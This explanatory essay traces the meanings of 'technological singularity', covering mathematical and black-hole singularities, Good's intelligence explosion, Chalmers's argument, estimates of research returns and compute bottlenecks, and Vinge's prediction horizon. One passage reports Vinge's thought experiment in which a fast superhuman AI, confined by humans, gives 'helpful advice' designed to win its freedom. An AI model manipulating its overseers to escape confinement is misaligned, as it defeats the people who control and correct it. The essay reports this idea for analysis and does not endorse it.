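# What "technological singularity" means, and how speakers move between its meanings

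## What did "singularity" mean before it was applied to AI?

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in human history, usually one that machines more intelligent than people would bring about. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "We're now, like, in the singularity", and in December that the world was "on the eve of the singularity". Reporters covering these remarks defined the word differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) defines it as the point where AI advances too fast for people to control or comprehend. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), written the same day as Sanders's article and about the same remark, defines it as the point where change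 becomes too fast for people to follow.

Some of this confusion is older than AI. Mathematicians and physicists had the word first, and they already used it for several things.

### Points where a function breaks down

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving the way it does nearby. The simplest case is a point where the function has no finite value. One example is 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date, say year 10. At year 9 the function equals 1, at year 9.9 it equals 10, and at year 9.99 it equals 100. At year 10 the formula becomes 1 divided by 0, which has no value. Before year 10, the curve is smooth and every value is finite.

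A function can have a singularity without becoming infinite. The graph of a number's absolute value (its size, ignoring any minus sign) is a V with a sharp corner at zero, and mathematicians call that corner a singularity too, because the curve has no single slope there. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word in its technological sense, described a mathematical singularity in this wider way, as a place where some regularity is lost. His slides for a conference lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), add: "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

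The distinction matters because one common objection to the technological singularity is that nothing in the real world becomes infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complained that people were dismissing the whole subject on that ground. The objection is a good one against claims that require an infinity, but most claims about the singularity don't require one.

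### The center of a black hole and its edge

A black hole is a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape. It forms when matter, such as the core of a very massive star, collapses under its own gravity and nothing can stop it. Popular writing about AI often conflates two parts of a black hole.

The singularity is at the center of a black hole. Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, a chapter of an astronomy textbook, describes it as a place of zero volume and infinite density, where the known laws of physics break down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), however, reports that physicists have no fully satisfactory definition of a singularity. The most widely accepted approach looks for a path through space and time that ends after a finite time for a traveler following it. Many physicists think the infinity marks where general relativity,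 Einstein's theory of gravity, fails, and that a better theory is needed to describe what happens there.

The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity from which nothing can return. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would lie about three kilometers from the center. A traveler falling in crosses the horizon before she reaches the singularity. If she sends out a flash of light with every tick of her watch, distant observers see the flashes arrive at longer and longer intervals, and they never see the flash she sends as she crosses. She notices nothing unusual at that moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she could not locate the horizon with any measurements made on the spot, however precise.

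People who say that nobody can see past the technological singularity are therefore describing a black hole's horizon but using the name for what lies at its center. According to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called Vinge's school of thought the "Event Horizon" school. The analogy is only partly apt, because a black hole's horizon permanently hides its inside from people who stay outside, whereas people who cannot foresee the 2040s will find out about them by living through them. The analogy may also appeal to people who think the singularity has already begun and that daily life has hardly changed, since a traveler notices nothing when crossing the horizon. But if nobody can detect the crossing as it happens, the analogy gives them little basis for announcing it.

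### Two kinds of fast growth

Simple arithmetic shows that technology can grow exponentially without "exploding" around some date, although people often conclude from exponential growth that it must.

An economy that starts at size 1 and doubles every 1,000 years is growing exponentially, which means its doubling time is constant. After 10,000 years it is 1,024 times its original size. After 100,000 years its size is a number with 31 digits. It will eventually pass any finite size, but it will not become infinite on any date.

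Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes 1,000 years, the second 500, and the third 250. Two doublings take 1,500 years and three take 1,750. Each further doubling takes half the time remaining before year 2,000, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

| Doublings | Size | Year reached, constant doubling time | Year reached, halving doubling time |
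|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 3,000 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 | 1,998 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,000 | about 17 hours before year 2,000 |

At each doubling, the size of the second economy is exactly 2,000/(2,000 − t), which is again the function 1/(T − t), multiplied by 2,000. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, because after the last row the whole economy would have to double in about eight hours, and then again in about four.

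Sandberg sets out a standard equation for the growth of knowledge, in which the amount added per year is proportional to the existing stock raised to some power, φ. If φ is exactly 1, twice the knowledge produces twice as much new knowledge per year, so the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If φ is 2, twice the knowledge produces four times as much, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. For any φ above 1, knowledge becomes infinite on a finite date, though that date may be remote. With φ at 1.1 and a first doubling of 1,000 years, each doubling is only about 7 percent quicker than the one before, and knowledge becomes infinite after about 14,900 years. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and knowledge never becomes infinite.

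An exponential curve also looks the same from every point on it. In the first economy, people in year 0 and people in year 50,000 would both see that the economy had doubled over the past 1,000 years and would double again over the next 1,000. The point where the curve seems to "take off" on a graph depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A hyperbola has one special date, which is the same for everyone on the curve. In the second economy that date is year 2,000, which is 2,000 years away for people in year 0 and 500 years away for people in year 1,500.

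So an exponential trend cannot by itself single out a date for the singularity. Someone has to add a threshold, such as computers matching the human brain. Popular explanations tend to skip this step. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, traces the name to a function that has shot off toward infinity, and identifies that function as the exponential trend in technology described by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But an exponential curve is finite on every date, even if the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as Kurzweil also proposes.

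Hyperbolas sometimes fit real data, as Heinz von Foerster found for world population, and such a fit can be informative even though the quantity never becomes infinite. The equation may describe growth well for a long time, but something else must take over by the date on which it gives infinity. Sandberg quotes the researchers Johansen and Sornette, who say singularities are always idealizations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Many physicists treat the center of a black hole in much the same way.

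### The remark that Ulam recorded

The word passed from mathematics to human history in a memorial essay for John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

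That sentence is the whole record, and later writers have relied heavily on it. In it, Ulam paraphrases an undated conversation without quotation marks, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and it comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both men knew well, for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of tending to infinity. If they meant it in that strict sense, it suggests wild behavior more than endless growth, but Ulam's essay does not show whether they did.

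In the lecture that made the idea famous, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited von Neumann with the word but observed that he seemed to be "thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. This difference persists. Stanciuc's definition, in which change outruns people's ability to follow it, is close to von Neumann's remark of the 1950s and, unlike Vinge's, does not strictly need a superhuman machine.

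### The vocabulary of AI, and four claims

Four terms from AI research come up constantly in what people have said since.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary, and much of the disagreement is over which people and which work. In his influential analysis *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers avoided the term AGI. He defined human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average person, and used a separate label for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. These standards are far enough apart that two speakers can agree about what the machines can do but disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

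Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers suggested calling a system superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Accounts differ on how much people may still contribute. Sanders describes a process that needs no human input, while Stanciuc says only that AI builds better versions of itself. By Stanciuc's looser definition, a laboratory where AI speeds up the human researchers might already qualify.

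Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose start and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Most writers now call these slow and fast takeoffs.

Chalmers cites a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that uses the same halving arithmetic. It assumes that computer speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. These intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the process well before then, but he thinks it could still carry machines far beyond human ability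 in a relatively short time.

Four claims now share the name "singularity". The intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, is the claim that machines good enough to design better machines will set off a runaway rise in machine intelligence. The prediction horizon is Vinge's claim that people's present models of the future stop working past a certain point. The merger forecast is Kurzweil's claim that people will join with machine intelligence, and so multiply their own, by about 2045. Hyperbolic growth is the claim that technology or the economy follows a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the curve reaches infinity on a finite date.

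Other writers have divided the meanings differently. Sandberg counted nine in the literature and found that many authors, including Vinge, combined several of them. Chalmers took Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense. He also described a looser sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

A speaker uses the word in a strong sense when asserting any of the four claims: a runaway, a limit to foresight, a merger of people with machines, or an explosion of growth. Each could turn out to be false. In its weak sense, the word only labels a period of fast AI progress, leaving little to test beyond the progress itself. For example, Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity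 on January 1, while conceding that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The evidence Stripe gave Kahn was a surge in new businesses and in their revenue, with sign-ups rising 50 percent in a year, the company's biggest jump ever. That growth is striking, but it could have happened even if none of the four claims were true.

Some uses are harder to classify. Kahn himself defines the singularity as the point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. He could be restating Vinge's claim, or he could mean that the news has become tiring to follow. To tell which, we would need to know which people can't keep up, and whether they are only behind on their reading or can no longer forecast what comes next.

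## What is an intelligence explosion, and must it be sudden?

Of the four claims that share the name "singularity", the intelligence explosion comes closest to a formal argument, and researchers have begun to test its main premise. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, made the claim in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper about brains and machines. He opened the paper by asserting that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

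### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make.

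That last claim came with a condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Gizmodo pointed out in an article about Good, people who quote the passage often leave the condition out. Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. Without the condition, the claim reads as a promise. The condition is also odd, since Good expected the machine to explain how people could control it.

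Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

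Good (1962) had made a similar argument three years earlier. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to build one with that of a human baby, and slightly more to build "the baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow.

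Good did not call this a singularity. Chalmers credits Vinge with introducing that term in a 1983 opinion article, and Vinge quoted Good's 1965 passage in his 1993 lecture, *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The weak point in Good's argument is the step from "could design even better machines" to "explosion". Good gave no reason to think that each machine would be much better than the last, or that it would take less time to design. Suppose an ultraintelligent machine needed ten years to design a successor 1 percent better than itself, and so did every machine after it. Good's premises would all be true, but machine intelligence would rise by only about 10 percent in a century.

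### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part was false. He used "AI" to mean artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" to mean AI more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence.

1. People will build AI within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same exception.
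3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive within a few centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought that "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A rise from AI+ to superintelligence that took thirty years would satisfy his third premise.

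To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it faster. He saw little evidence for the objection that the brain relies partly on nonphysical processes that no machine can reproduce.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. They need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limit, because copying a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the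 training. The premise could still fail if human intelligence is at or near the limit of what anyone can build.

Good's reasoning supports the third premise. It depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. Greater intelligence might not make a system a better designer, intelligence might have a ceiling, or returns might diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the increases compound to no more than about 21 percent, however many generations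 there are.

An opponent can also attack how the argument measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. "Proportionate" therefore means little until someone specifies the units. Most later researchers have avoided the problem by replacing intelligence with something easier to measure, usually the amount of computation an AI system needs to reach a given level of performance.

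### Diminishing returns, and the number that decides the matter

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He objects that returns diminish because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each further improvement takes more work than the last.

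AI research has already used up some easy ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites the removal of duplicated text from training data, a technique that can only be discovered once. Other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, show the same pattern, with steady progress requiring ever more research effort, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

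People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly accept all this, but they reply that the amount of research would not stay constant either. If AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. Better software makes the next idea harder to find but also adds researchers to look for it, and the question is which effect is larger.

Researchers express the answer as a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input (all the research done so far). If that input doubles and software becomes twice as efficient, r is 1. If software becomes four times as efficient, its efficiency has doubled twice, so r is 2.

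Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that a feedback loop accelerates progress only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research it does per month. But doubling efficiency again requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If r is 1, it takes the same time, and if r is 0.5, it takes twice as long.

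The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Curve reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11 | 8.2 years | 22.6 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | never |
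| 0.83 | 12, 13.8, 15.9 | 20.6 years | never |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years | never |

Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1 and exponential if r equals 1, so diminishing returns defeat the argument only if they push r below 1. Thorstad needs to show more than that ideas get harder to find, because every row of the table is compatible with that.

Whether r exceeds 1 matters less in the short run than the debate about it suggests. An r of 1.07 technically produces an intelligence explosion and an r of 1 does not, but the thousandfold improvement takes 8.2 years in the first case and 10 in the second. Someone living through the first few years could hardly tell these two cases apart, though the difference between 1.07 and 2 would be much easier to notice.

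### Acceleration without a jump

Even the fastest case in the table is a smooth curve, with no jumps. With r at 2, the efficiency of software after t months is (41/(41 − t))², which is the function 1/(T − t) again, squared and rescaled. Efficiency rises by about 5 percent in the first month and 21 percent in the thirty-first, and it more than doubles in the thirty-ninth. Until very near the end, growth is only somewhat faster each month than in the month before.

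The process could look like a jump to someone who checked rarely. Annual surveys would show that software had improved 2-fold in the first year, about 3-fold in the second and about 12-fold in the third. The formula reaches infinity before the fourth survey, so something must have stopped or changed the process by then.

Good's claim therefore requires acceleration but no discontinuity. A discontinuity in machine ability would need some further cause, such as a single discovery that made AI systems ten times as efficient overnight. That may be possible, but Good's argument doesn't imply it. Thorstad's "discontinuity in human history" concerns human affairs, where even a smooth rise in machine ability could cause an abrupt break, much as steadily rising water eventually goes over the top of a dam.

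How long the explosion lasts depends on r and on how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling took ten years instead of one, the runaway with r at 2 would last about 34 years. People could then watch most of it happen, debate it and pass laws, as believers in a slow takeoff expect.

### Estimates of r

Most estimates of r come from a model that the economist Charles Jones devised for the whole economy. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has been growing at a continuous rate of 0.92 per year (about 2.5-fold annually), and research staff at the leading laboratories at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). These rates give an r of 1.07.

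Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. Tom Davidson of Forethought produced two, one with Eth and one with Houlden. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Tadepalli leaves out the reinforcement learning estimate. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024.

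| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

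Four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and it depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill obtained it by using the number of published papers as the measure. They also tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers since 2022. Computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 per year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If computing gets two thirds of the weight, as they propose, research inputs grew at about 1.15 and r is about 0.96, which is below 1 and roughly half the first estimate.

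Both measures are flawed because ideas spread between fields and institutions. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a standard part of language models that owes much to computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves out that research, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic work the company learned from. Ho and Whitfill suspect these gaps make r look too low, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would reduce the measured growth of inputs.

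The numerator is at least as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of how fast training algorithms improve, which run from 1.5 times per year for small models to 10 times per year for the whole process of making a model. If we divide these by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff, r could be from about 0.5 to 2.7. The estimates measure somewhat different things, so this range exaggerates the disagreement, but it includes values that imply a quick fizzle and values that imply a runaway that would be over in a few years.

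Some of the more elaborate forecasts also rely on guesswork. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the numbers seem better founded than they are. The same worry seems fair for most of this literature, including the table above.

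### Would the chips run out?

The calculation so far assumes that AI researchers need only their own labor. In practice they also need chips to run experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, most of them may end up waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter using a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which computing counts for two thirds of research output and labor for one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers, with no new chips, then raises research output by only 26 percent. This divides r by three. Their central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, so each doubling takes about one and a half times as long as the last. Every central estimate in the table would fall below 1. Eth and Davidson give only a range, and the top of it would still be above 1.

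In the Cobb–Douglas formula, extra labor always helps a little, but in other formulas its benefit has a ceiling. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through one in which labor and computing are harder to substitute for each other. With a commonly used value for that difficulty, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most.

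Much of what worries people about an intelligence explosion could still happen under a ceiling of that kind, even though the ceiling rules out infinity. At 30 times the normal speed, a year of software progress would take about 12 days. Anyone who uses the bottleneck to argue that nothing dramatic can happen has to show that the ceiling is much lower, which takes evidence about how much a shortage of chips slows research.

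Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply that evidence with data from leading AI companies, and got opposite results from two models. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In their baseline model, labor and computing are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop the process. Their alternative model accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing as AI models grow. There the elasticity is close to zero, so extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips.

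The disagreement is therefore partly about how research works. If ideas that succeed in small experiments also succeed in the largest models, then many AI researchers can make progress with the chips they have. They might also learn more from each experiment by designing it more carefully. If researchers can only find out what works by testing it at full scale, they can't make much progress with those chips, even with more careful designs. Ho and Whitfill propose to settle the question by experiment, for example by giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes and comparing how much they discover. They admit that the most informative tests would need enough chips to train a frontier model, which few organizations have.

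There is also a limit on how much research can happen at once. The Jones model leaves this limit out, so a sudden increase in AI researchers produces nearly instant progress in the model. Ho and Whitfill consider this implausible because some experiments take time to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Their objection is a reason to expect even a successful explosion to be less sudden than the simplest equations imply.

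### More researchers or better ones

The models above treat many weak researchers as equal to fewer strong ones. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Good, by contrast, imagined machines that were better designers than people, and did not suppose that their advantage would come from their numbers.

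Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing, on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without increasing the total supply of AI labor. A lasting acceleration requires returns above 1 on both.

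The efficiency return is the 1.07 given earlier. To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's test set, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend due to larger computers, Tadepalli estimated a capability return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

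Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. A firmer finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest progress had one.

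Tadepalli says explicitly that the model leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments and for training new AI models. The 49 percent figure therefore does not reflect the strongest objection to a software-driven explosion. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, the figure is much too high.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's word "unquestionably". They argue that even machines that can fully replace human AI researchers may not cause an explosion if returns diminish or some part of the process becomes a bottleneck. They also distinguish two ideas that other writers often conflate. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without any growth in human labor, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which is a stricter standard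 than Good's.

They test for a self-sustaining acceleration by multiplying three numbers: the return to research (r), how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress speeds itself up. Using a capability index published by Epoch AI, they calculate that this would happen if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) arrived.

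On those numbers, the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration in September 2026, though they found evidence that it was getting stronger. The calculation is rough, and AI companies have published little of the data needed to improve it. For example, there is no public data on how much they spend running AI models for their own research.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect acceleration to come in spurts, because AI will probably help with some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI eliminates almost all the computing one of them needs. The total falls by nearly half, but further large savings have to come from the other process. Some parts also have a limit on how far they can improve. A program that already gets 50 percent of the possible speed out of a chip can become at most twice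 as fast. An observer could see doubling times shorten for several months, with r apparently well above 1, and mistake a spurt for the start of a runaway.

An intelligence explosion might also stay narrow. AI systems could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without improving nearly as fast at work whose results are harder to judge. The measures AI companies use for research would then rise explosively, while the rest of the economy changed much less. Chalmers anticipated this in 2010. He noted that an ability that improves itself will improve other abilities only if they are correlated with it, and he thought this more likely for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

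## What did Vinge mean by a point beyond which prediction fails?

Good's argument is about how machine intelligence might grow, and Vernor Vinge added a claim about what people can know. He thought once minds more intelligent than people exist, the models people use to think about the future will stop working. The idea came from a difficulty in writing fiction.

### The wall that novelists ran into

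Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled reasoning that soon after machines matched human intelligence, people would no longer be the source of new ideas, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

Vinge published this idea in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and predicted that the world would pass far beyond human understanding. These are two different claims. Physicists can hope for a better theory of a black hole's center, but if the world passes beyond human understanding, no theory that people could follow will help. Vinge was still moving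 between the two claims fifteen years later.

In the *Omni* piece, Vinge also wrote that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place their wildest inventions millions of years away, but now even stories about travel between the planets seemed to belong to an age after humans.

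But a novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about the world, because forecasters, unlike novelists, don't need characters whose thoughts readers can follow. Someone might be unable to write a page of conversation between superhuman minds and still correctly forecast that those minds will cover the Moon with solar panels.

### The 1993 lecture

Vinge gave the lecture at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. AI enthusiasts had been promising results "in thirty years" for thirty years, so he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Ten years later he still thought this reasonable, according to notes he added to a reprint of the lecture (Vinge 2013, *Technological Singularity*).

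He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

1. Researchers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman mind.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

In the third and fourth routes, people become the superhuman minds. Vinge called improving people with the help of computers "intelligence amplification". He thought it was easier than building a mind from nothing, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to develop. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

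Vinge argued by analogy that there would be a break with the past. Animals can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection does. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if?" simulations in their heads. A superhuman mind would run such simulations much faster still, and Vinge expected its world to differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of animals. He called this a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

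The whole lecture depends on the superhuman mind. Without one, Vinge expected the glut of riches mentioned earlier. People would probably see this period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Engineers would have superb hardware and no way to push it further. In his later notes, Vinge named software as the most likely cause of such a failure. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of that of hardware. Under that law, making hardware a million times better would improve software only twice as much as making it a thousand times better.

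In 1998, Vinge also suggested how people could tell which outcome was more likely. He would bet on the failure if programmers kept specifying every step of their software, and on the singularity if the most powerful systems became easier to describe in biological terms. Today's leading AI systems, which developers train instead of writing line by line, fit the second description fairly well.

### Fast minds and different minds

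Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that people could not keep one locked up. He asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. After some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set her free. Ten years for her would be about five minutes for her masters.

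Vinge called a mind weakly superhuman if it thinks as a person does, only faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind, and he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to a single human insight. At the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he guessed that strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He doubted that human ideas of good and evil would fit such minds, since those ideas depend on selves being separate and lasting.

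The claim that the future will be beyond understanding rests mainly on strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind has thoughts that a person could have had, given enough time, so people could follow its conclusions if it explained them. But its speed could still make it hard to forecast what it will do by a given date. Three weeks at a million times human speed is more than 57,000 years of thought, and nobody living 57,000 years ago could have foreseen a stock exchange. If fast minds could act on the world as quickly as they think, they could therefore make long-range forecasts fail, though the results might still make sense to people afterward.

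### The argument step by step

Vinge never set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. Minds more intelligent than any person will come to exist.
2. Those minds will then make the decisions and discoveries that most shape the future.
3. To predict exactly what a mind will do, a forecaster has to be as intelligent as that mind.
4. So, once such minds exist, people will be unable to predict the future exactly.

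The conclusion is true but nearly trivial, because people already can't predict the future exactly. To conclude that there is a point beyond which prediction fails, we have to delete "exactly" from the third premise and the conclusion, but that makes the third premise false.

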